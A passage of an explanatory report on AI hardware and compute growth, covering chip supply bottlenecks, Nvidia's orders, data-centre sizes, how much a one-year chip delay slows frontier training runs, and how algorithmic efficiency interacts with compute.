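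The total stock passed 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 38 million at the end of 2026 and 94 million a year later, close to Dean's forecast for AI 2027.

### What limits the number of chips

Each accelerator needs processor dies, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of these sets the output:

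chips = the smallest of (wafers ÷ wafers per chip), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip)

Epoch AI has estimated how fast each supply grew and how much of it went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. The growth figures come from Epoch AI's component data and the shares from a separate Epoch AI analysis:

| Input | Growth, late 2024 to late 2025 | Share used by the four designers in 2025 |
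|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging capacity | ×1.9 | over 90% |
| HBM, by value | ×1.5 | over 90% |
| Wafers from 3- to 5-nanometre processes | ×1.3 | about 12% |

Packaging was the first bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Industry reports put capacity at 90,000–110,000 for the end of 2026, which would be about 1.4 times the 2025 level and a slower rate of growth.

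Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. US export controls largely ended HBM sales to China, but US designers' demand grew more than enough to absorb the supply, partly because the B300 and TPU v7 carry so much memory. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

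Wafers limited supply less because AI companies could outbid makers of phones and PCs for them. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 mm², so a million Rubin chips, with two dies each, would need about 31,000 wafers if every die worked. If a third of the dies were faulty, the chips would need about a tenth of the 445,000 three-nanometre wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world produced in the last quarter of 2025. But other AI chips need the same wafers, and Rubin moves Nvidia's demand from TSMC's five-nanometre family to its three-nanometre one. Epoch AI therefore expects wafers to become a tighter constraint over the next few years.

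These limits also affect which chips are worth making. Rubin Ultra, as announced, needs about 3.5 times Rubin's memory for twice the speed. If the supply of HBM is fixed, using it all for Rubin Ultra would provide about 40% less total computing speed than using it all for Rubin. A memory shortage gives Nvidia a reason to fit less memory than it announced, unless customers value the extra capacity enough to pay for it.

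### Power and money

Electricity limits how many chips owners can run, and the chips' total power demand is growing much faster than their number. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 needed about 2.1 gigawatts, twice as much as those sold a year earlier, according to the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales table, which has none for Amazon's oldest chips, so these figures exclude them. With the usual doubling for cooling and other equipment, that quarter's sales needed more than 4 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity.

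If compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 34 to 40% a year, the power needed for each quarter's chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. The evidence that power has already limited chip sales is weaker than the evidence that memory or packaging has. Epoch AI warns that chips will sit in warehouses if the grid can't power them. A power shortage would probably first lengthen the wait between delivery and use, and only later reduce orders.

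Buyers also have to finance the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Suppliers now help fund their customers. Nvidia's guarantees reached a maximum of $118 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware, including $105 billion of credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Chip volume could therefore fall short of what the factories can produce if lenders become more cautious.

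### What Nvidia's orders imply for 2027 and 2028

Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments total $390 billion, up from $119 billion in April 2026. Of that total, $69 billion is due in the rest of fiscal 2027, $203 billion in fiscal 2028 (which covers nearly all of calendar 2027), $92 billion in fiscal 2029, and $26 billion in later years.

Judging by its sales forecast, Nvidia has already ordered most of its supply for 2027. It expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028. Its results and forecast for the last three quarters of fiscal 2027 total about $342 billion. If the first quarter was no larger than the second, full-year revenue is at most about $440 billion, which makes the forecast for fiscal 2028 at most about $770 billion. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73%, which implies production costs of up to roughly $215 billion. The $203 billion in existing orders is more than nine-tenths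 of that amount.

The match isn't exact, because some commitments reserve factory capacity and some parts will go into chips that Nvidia sells the following year. Suppliers could also deliver late, even though Nvidia is obliged to buy. Still, the commitments are strong evidence that Nvidia has already arranged most of the supply it needs to meet its 2027 forecast. Kress said in November that demand still exceeded supply and that Nvidia might prepay suppliers to speed up their expansion.

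Total compute can grow faster than revenue, even if Nvidia sells fewer chips. If Nvidia sold only GB300 racks one year and only Rubin racks the next, 75% more revenue at Morgan Stanley's estimated rack prices would correspond to about 10% fewer chips but three times the total eight-bit speed. In practice, Nvidia will sell a mix of products in both years, and it plans new prices for fiscal 2028. If performance per dollar instead grew at its usual 30 to 49% a year, 75% more spending would buy 2.3 to 2.6 times as much compute. Nvidia's forecast is therefore consistent with the recent trend continuing through 2027.

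The orders are less informative about 2028. The drop to $92 billion for fiscal 2029 mostly reflects how far ahead Nvidia places orders. Its total commitments more than tripled in six months, so the fiscal 2029 figure is likely to rise and is best read as a minimum.

Other makers are expanding too. Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, more than triple the figure a year earlier, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, said its AI business might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Broadcom and Nvidia compete for much of the same memory and packaging, so their plans depend on suppliers expanding enough for both.

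### From delivery to use

Chip sales totals include chips that AI companies can't use yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia recording a sale and OpenAI getting access to the chips.

With fast growth, even a short lag makes a large difference. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and every chip starts work L years after delivery, then:

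share of delivered compute in use = 2.5^(−L)

The share is 80% with a three-month lag and 63% with a six-month lag. A constant lag delays when compute becomes available but doesn't change its growth rate. Cutting the lag from two months to one, as Nvidia says the largest cloud companies did with Rubin, gives a one-time gain of about 8%.

Some finished chips take a while to reach a customer. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably because it was waiting for permission to export them to China.

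### Older chips stay in use

New generations usually add to the supply of compute before they replace any of it. If the compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires a chip, the past year's sales make up 60% of the total stock, and chips more than three years old make up only 6%. Retirements therefore hardly affect the total while growth is this fast. They would matter much more if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, because chips more than three years old would then make up 30% of the stock.

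Developers stop training frontier models on chips before the chips wear out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Owners can then use the chips to run models or train smaller ones.

Rental prices suggest that this later use is valuable. The Technology Express (2026), citing a SemiAnalysis index, reported that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found customers renewing H100 contracts, in some cases until 2028, at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out of Hopper chips.

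Rental prices kept rising later in the year. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* (2026) put the H100 at close to $3 an hour and the B200 at $5.50 to $5.80, up from just under $5 in January. Even the A100, released in 2020, had reportedly become more expensive.

An H100 rented all year at $2.35 an hour earns about $20,600, while its own electricity costs roughly $600. Buildings, staff and repairs add to the cost, but an owner would still lose money by switching the chip off. The exception is a site with no spare power, where an old chip may take up electricity that a Rubin could use to do several times as much work.

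The rise in rents on old chips suggests that a shortage of chips held back growth, since weaker demand for compute should have lowered rents. Rents could still fall quickly once Rubin becomes plentiful, so high rents now are weak evidence of what an H100 will earn in 2028.

### China's separate supply

US export controls have largely separated China's chip supply from everyone else's. Nvidia's current forecast excludes data-centre computing revenue from China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

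Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, made roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Its share of compute is smaller because its chips are slower. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, with memory as the main bottleneck. Huawei has developed its own HBM, but it is unclear how fast its Chinese partner, CXMT, can increase production.

Huawei's chips also take longer to make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, takes about eight months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend chip. TSMC takes about three months for similar processes. SMIC also gets far fewer working dies from each wafer.

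Outside estimates differ even on Huawei's past output. *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, but Epoch AI's January table lists 600,000 for 2025.

This uncertainty hardly affects the world total because Nvidia supplies so much more compute than Huawei. Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 under the most optimistic assumptions in a report summarised by TrendForce. If all the 2027 chips were Ascend 960s, at about one H100e each, they would add about 4 million H100e that year. Nvidia sold more than half that amount in the third quarter of 2025.

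### Is performance or volume easier to predict?

A particular chip's performance two years ahead is easier to predict than how many its maker will sell. The chip's roadmap specification narrows the range of likely performance, although the number of dies may still change. Sales volumes have no comparable guide, and yearly changes in the number of chips Nvidia sold have ranged from a slight fall to a 2.7-fold rise. Even for past quarters, most of Epoch AI's estimates of sales volumes have a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

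The average performance of all chips sold is harder to predict than the performance of any one chip, because it also depends on how quickly buyers switch to the new generation. If Nvidia's unit sales were split evenly between Rubin and Blackwell, the average would be 5.7 H100e per chip. If Rubin made up 80% of sales and Blackwell the rest, it would be 7.6.

Total compute has grown more steadily than either the number of chips or the performance per chip. In the three years of Nvidia's sales above, compute growth ranged from 2.4-fold to 4.6-fold, while chip numbers and performance per chip each had at least one year when growth was about zero or below. The two tend to offset each other because makers can put the same wafers, memory and money into many small chips or fewer large ones. If Nvidia does drop the four-die version of Rubin Ultra, each package will have half the promised speed, but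 the same wafers will yield twice as many packages.

A forecast that multiplies separate guesses about speed and volume ignores the connection between them and overstates the uncertainty. A forecast can avoid this problem by starting from expected spending and component supply, then applying a growth rate for performance per dollar. The length of the forecast also matters because new architectures arrive about two years apart. A two-year forecast usually spans one full changeover, while a one-year forecast can fall entirely within a period of slow or fast growth.

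## What do successive generations imply for frontier training runs?

The amount of computing in a training run is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × duration

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At their 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, those chips could have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about a third.

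A new generation raises the second factor, but it can lower the others. Engineers need time to reach good utilisation on a new chip, and a given site can power fewer chips if each one draws more.

### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4- to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's total.

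Larger runs may well have happened since, because most leading labs don't publish their training compute. When a lab gives too little information, Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is half a year of growth at the current rate. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. If the trend has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run would be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP now, but outsiders can't confirm that.

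An older Epoch AI analysis of runs since 2018 separated the growth into its parts:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance per chip | ×1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | ×1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | ×1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because different models lack different data. Utilisation also rose by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth, and more chips and longer runs account for the rest.

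### The machines behind the runs

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on more than 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They counted a system if it stood on one campus, could train large models and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They then fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating:

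| Leading systems | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | ×2.5 |
| … from more chips | ×1.6 |
| … from better chips | ×1.6 |
| Power | ×2.0 |
| Performance per watt | ×1.34 |
| Hardware cost | ×1.9 |

Performance per chip grew faster in this dataset than the 38% a year that Pilz and colleagues cite for 16-bit chips in general, probably because the leading systems use the leading chips. The data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

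Assuming 40% utilisation, the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, so the size of the biggest machine has not strictly limited the biggest run. This comparison leaves out the compute that labs also need for experiments.

The largest sites have since grown faster than the study's trend. The rows up to November 2026 are Epoch AI's estimates of existing capacity, and the later ones are its projections:

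| Date | Largest data centre | Capacity (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 0.10 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 0.30 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 0.69 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1.5 |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (for Google DeepMind) | 2.0 |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 |

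If the 2.5-fold annual trend continues from the 200,000 chips that Colossus 1 had in March 2025, it reaches about 0.9 million H100e in November 2026 and 2.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI estimates 3.3-fold annual growth for the record since August 2024, but from only ten observations. When Epoch AI added random errors of a realistic size to the data, the estimate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold.

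Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Building plans change, as chip roadmaps do. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That would have been over ten times the capacity of the largest site in December 2025. In its newer projections, Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to have 0.9 million H100e in February 2027 and other sites to set the later capacity records.

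### One gigawatt for 100 days

Suppose a lab devotes a whole one-gigawatt site to one training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The calculation below uses each chip's peak dense 8-bit throughput and, as before, doubles its rated power to cover the site's other equipment. Nvidia has not published a power rating for Rubin Ultra, so the calculation assumes that its four dies draw twice as much power as Rubin's two.

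| | GB300 | Rubin | Rubin Ultra (four dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power per package (watts) | 1,400 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Power including overhead (watts) | 2,800 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Packages at the site | 357,000 | 278,000 | 139,000 |
| 8-bit peak per package (trillion FLOP/s) | 5,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |
| Peak of the whole site (FLOP/s) | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Training compute at 30% utilisation (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
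| Training compute at 20% utilisation (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 × 10²⁷ |

For example, at 30% utilization, 357,000 GB300 GPUs would perform 357,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is nine times the compute used to train Grok 4, so the site could repeat that training in 11 days.

At equal utilisation, Rubin would give the site 2.7 times as much training compute as the GB300, but that estimate is too optimistic for now. In the benchmarks described earlier, the training gain per chip was typically about two-thirds of the ratio of peak performance. So if the GB300 reaches 30% utilisation, Rubin should reach about 20%, which reduces the site's gain to 1.8-fold. The gain is only 1.6-fold using the twofold gain per chip that Nvidia measured on DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in those tests.

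The number format matters as much as utilisation. If all the arithmetic were 16-bit, replacing GB300s with Rubins would raise the site's peak by only 24%, because each Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as a GB300 at 16-bit but needs 1.3 times the power. With FP4, the gain would be 81%.

Rubin Ultra doesn't increase this site's total compute, because each package is twice as fast but the site can power only half as many. Any improvement would have to come from better efficiency, which Nvidia hasn't quantified. Memory and a larger scale-up domain might raise utilisation.

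If Feynman's performance per watt is twice Rubin's, the same site would provide about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 30% utilisation, or 1.7 × 10²⁸ at 20%. A doubling is plausible because TSMC's A16 process would supply most of it, and because growth of 34% a year also gives a factor of two over two and a half years. All of these runs appear small enough to avoid the data-movement limits estimated earlier for 72-chip racks.

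The power estimate is the weakest input. At Nvidia's own figure of 2,500 watts per Rubin, a gigawatt would power 400,000 chips and the total would be 44% higher. Utilisation could also be much lower than in the table. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% for the main stage of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold in China. For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, they assumed 5 to 20%, because the model spends much of that time generating text. If half of the 100 days went to reinforcement learning at 10% and the rest ran at 30%, total training compute would be a third lower.

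At the hourly costs Ibarra and colleagues estimated, the run would cost about $2.0 billion on GB300s and $2.4 billion on Rubins. If Rubin ran at 20% utilisation and the GB300 at 30%, each dollar would buy about 1.5 times as much training compute on Rubin as on the GB300.

A run of this size on Rubin has probably not started yet. It would need 278,000 chips, which is within the range of estimates for the total number Nvidia sold in Rubin's first quarter, and by November Nvidia had racks running at five or more cloud companies.

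### What a one-year slip costs

Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and better chips contribute a factor of 1.4. If chips don't improve for a year and everything else grows as usual, compute rises only 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6-fold. A run at the end of that year is then 1.4 times smaller than planned. Once growth returns to 5-fold a year, making up a factor of 1.4 takes:

delay = ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5 = 0.21 years, or about 2.5 months

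So a one-year slip in chips delays a given amount of training compute by much less than a year. The delay is the length of the slip multiplied by the chips' share of total growth, on a logarithmic scale. It gets longer when the other sources of growth are weaker:

| What limits growth | Total growth per year | From better chips | Delay from a one-year slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new: Epoch AI's trend continues | ×5 | ×1.4 | 2.5 months |
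| The same, with the supercomputer study's rate per chip | ×5 | ×1.6 | 3.5 months |
| Power doubles each year and run length is constant | ×2.8 | ×1.4 | 3.9 months |
| Runs grow only as fast as the world's sales of AI compute | ×2.5 | ×1.4 | 4.4 months |
| Power and run length are both constant | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | 12 months |

OpenAI's expansion fits the lower end. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster over the same two years, from about 103,000 to 1.74 million H100e. Capacity per watt therefore rose about 1.3-fold a year and total capacity about 4-fold, which gives a delay of roughly two and a half months.

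The calculation assumes that every later generation also arrives a year late. If only one generation slips, the gap eventually closes. The calculation also assumes that labs would have switched to the new chips immediately, that utilisation stays the same, and that nobody buys extra chips to compensate.

Another assumption is that chips improve smoothly, but new generations arrive about every two years. At 1.4-fold a year, each generation improves on the last by a factor of about 2. If a lab planned a run for the day a new generation was due and the chips were late, it would have only about half the compute it planned for. With everything else growing 3.6-fold a year, the lab would need about six and a half months to reach the planned compute on old chips. The delay would not affect a run planned for the month before the scheduled launch.

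The reported Kyber delay might reduce training compute by less than the formula implies. James wrote that the delay would leave Nvidia without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond its current rack design, Oberon. But a site limited by power gets about the same peak compute from Rubin and Rubin Ultra, so it would mainly lose the larger scale-up domain, which matters more for running very large models quickly than for training them.

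A late data centre can delay frontier training runs more than a late chip can. The number of chips has historically grown 1.69-fold a year, and by the same formula, a year without that growth would delay growth in training compute by 3.9 months.

### How labs can make up for late chips

The simplest response is to use more of the old chips. Making up for a factor of 1.4 this way takes 40% more chips and power, and nearly 40% more money. A lab can't add a site for them at short notice, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. It can link several campuses for one run, but Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier scale.

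Renting existing chips adds compute faster than waiting for better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, an increase that would take about two-thirds of a year if chips improved 1.4-fold a year. In April 2026 Anthropic also signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google.

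The leading labs still have room to take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover research, training and serving users:

| Lab | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

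Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation. Much of the rest probably went to Google's and Meta's own recommendation systems, Google's cloud customers and smaller AI developers.

The labs are expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing 4-fold a year, and OpenAI's 3-fold. Revenue now covers much more of this spending than it once did. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the two companies' combined revenue at $105 billion a year by August, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026.

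This source of growth is temporary. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, they would reach that share in three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's, and a chip delay would set them back more. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4-fold growth at that point would require capital spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

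Labs can also train for longer. Stretching a 100-day run to 140 days makes up for a factor of 1.4 and delays the model by only 40 days. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but the Epoch AI analysis of training times suggests that this could end after 2027. A very long run ties a lab to old hardware and methods, and a competitor that starts later with a better cluster can overtake it. If the compute available to a new run grows by a factor g each year, the run length that gives the most compute by a fixed finishing date is:

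best length = 1 ÷ ln g years

The best run length is ten months at 3.3-fold growth a year, the rate for the largest data centres. If chips stop improving and the rate falls to 2.4-fold, it rises to about 14 months, so a long delay in new chips makes longer runs more worthwhile. Better training methods shorten the best length. If they triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, it falls to about five months at 3.3-fold growth.

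### How much of a lab's compute goes into the final run?

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of a lab's compute. Denain and Wu compared the cost of such runs with total spending on compute for research and development:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
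| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, rely on their stock-market listing documents. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each model, and one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total. Still, all three shares are below 30%. These are shares of spending, and final runs may account for a larger share of FLOP because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

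Serving users takes much of the remaining compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research that year and $2.7 billion on serving, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. If OpenAI still devotes a tenth of its research compute to final runs, those runs use about 5% of its total compute. At its end-of-2025 capacity and 30% utilisation, 5% of a year's 8-bit compute is about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Grok 4's training compute.

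On those numbers, OpenAI could make up for a one-year delay in new chips by raising the share of its compute that goes to final training runs from 5% to 7%. A delay is harder to make up for in a single very large run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. He said that using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI needed them for users and experiments. By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s would have been only about 11% of OpenAI's capacity.

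Shifting compute in this way protects the final training run but takes compute from experiments and users, which the slip has already left with less than the lab had planned. The 2.5-month delay therefore applies to the size of the training run, and the effect on the model's quality could be larger or smaller.

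## How much does the pace of hardware affect the pace of AI capability?

A lab can use more computing power to improve its AI in four ways. It can train a larger model on more data, give the model more practice through reinforcement learning, run more experiments to find better methods, or let the finished model use more computation on each task, for example by reasoning longer or running several copies at once.

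A new generation of chips matters most for inference, the computation done when a model is used. A lab without Rubins can train on up to twice as many GB300s instead. For inference, though, extra chips help little once each user gets the fastest speed the old chips can deliver. In the SemiAnalysis comparison described earlier, only Rubin could serve DeepSeek R1 at 350 tokens per second per user. Such speed matters for an agent that must take thousands of steps one after another.

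Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, so it should benefit from the same improvements in memory and links. However, Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300 in the one MLPerf test so far. Experiments probably depend least on new chips, because many are small enough to run side by side on old ones.

### Effective compute

Better training methods get more out of each operation. Analysts combine methods and hardware in one quantity:

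effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency

An efficiency of 3 means a lab needs a third of the compute that the older method needed for the same performance. If the physical compute of the largest runs grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year.

Policy papers such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) use the 3-fold figure, which comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on language models. Two more recent papers, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), give total gains over longer periods, which convert to somewhat lower yearly rates:

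| Task | Period | Total gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, to a fixed score | 2012–2019 | ×44 | ×1.7 |
| Language models, Ho and others | 2012–2023 | ×22,000 | ×2.5 |
| The same, with a later correction | 2012–2023 | about ×2,200 | ×2.0 |
| Matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019 | 2019–2026 | ×700 | ×2.5 |

Newer models used both better methods and more compute. In a 2025 correction, Whitfill argued that the original analysis had credited some of the effect of compute to the methods.

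### Do better methods need more compute to work?

All of these rates are based on the assumption that algorithms improve over time regardless of how much compute is available. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by switching the components of a small modern language model back to older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than 2-fold. Together, the improvements over an older design reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold obtained by multiplying their separate gains, because the improvements overlapped.

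Switching from LSTMs to Transformers saved more compute at larger scales. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, process a whole passage at once. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute used for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated advantage of even an early Transformer is 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data multiplies that gain by 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

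If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from two inventions whose benefits grew with compute. If a method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a lab whose compute grows 5-fold a year gains a further 1.6-fold a year from that method without inventing anything. That yearly gain ends if the lab's compute stops growing.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 19,000 times fewer than Nemotron 3 Ultra. The total is also below the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5 and covers nothing after 2023.

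The GPT-2 figure is the best evidence on the other side. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the 700-fold saving since 2019 excludes the switch to Transformers, the change that matters most in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Matching GPT-2 is also a fixed target, and a small one by today's standards, so a lab doesn't need a growing budget to benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the gains available at small scale came to less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods and scales, but they are hard to reconcile unless small-scale progress has been very fast since 2023.

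Benchmark scores haven't settled the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single capability score, uses a straight line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Progress that raises b helps small and large runs equally, while progress that raises k helps large runs more. The paper's main estimate assumes that only b changes. Testing that assumption would require comparing frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute, which the paper leaves to future work.

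Whether improvement in methods depends on compute matters less for chips than one might expect. The table uses the 5-fold and 3-fold rates as the trend and compares two extreme assumptions: that methods improve at the same rate regardless of compute, or that they improve only in step with it.

| Effective compute per year | Methods independent of compute | Methods tied to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | ×15 | ×15 |
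| Chips stop improving, everything else continues | ×10.7 (88% of the normal pace) | ×8.5 (79%) |
| Training compute stops growing altogether | ×3 (41%) | ×1 (0%) |

By the same reasoning as for training runs, a one-year delay in chips delays a given level of effective compute by 1.5 months if progress in methods does not depend on compute, and by 2.5 months if it does. This dispute would matter far more if a treaty, a financial crisis or a long power shortage halted all compute growth.

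### The case that compute sets the pace

The strongest argument for this position is that researchers need compute to find better methods, because ideas that look good in small experiments often fail in large ones and so have to be tested at scale. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year throughout the period these studies cover, so nobody has seen how fast methods improve when compute stops growing.

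Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labs can substitute researchers' work for computing power. Their first model suggested that substitution is easy, so research could speed up without more chips. Their second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, suggested that almost no substitution is possible. They had little data on research compute and wages, and the answer depends heavily on whether progress requires frontier-scale experiments.

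A compromise comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and their compute stays the same, progress speeds up 3.5-fold under a formula that lets labor substitute for compute. If labor couldn't substitute for compute, progress wouldn't speed up at all. Under the formula that allows substitution, chips that double a lab's research compute speed up progress by 37%.

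Inc. Russia reports that the UK AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter on 30 November 2026 that a shortage of compute could slow AI-run research, as could a lack of new training data and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

### The case that software can carry progress

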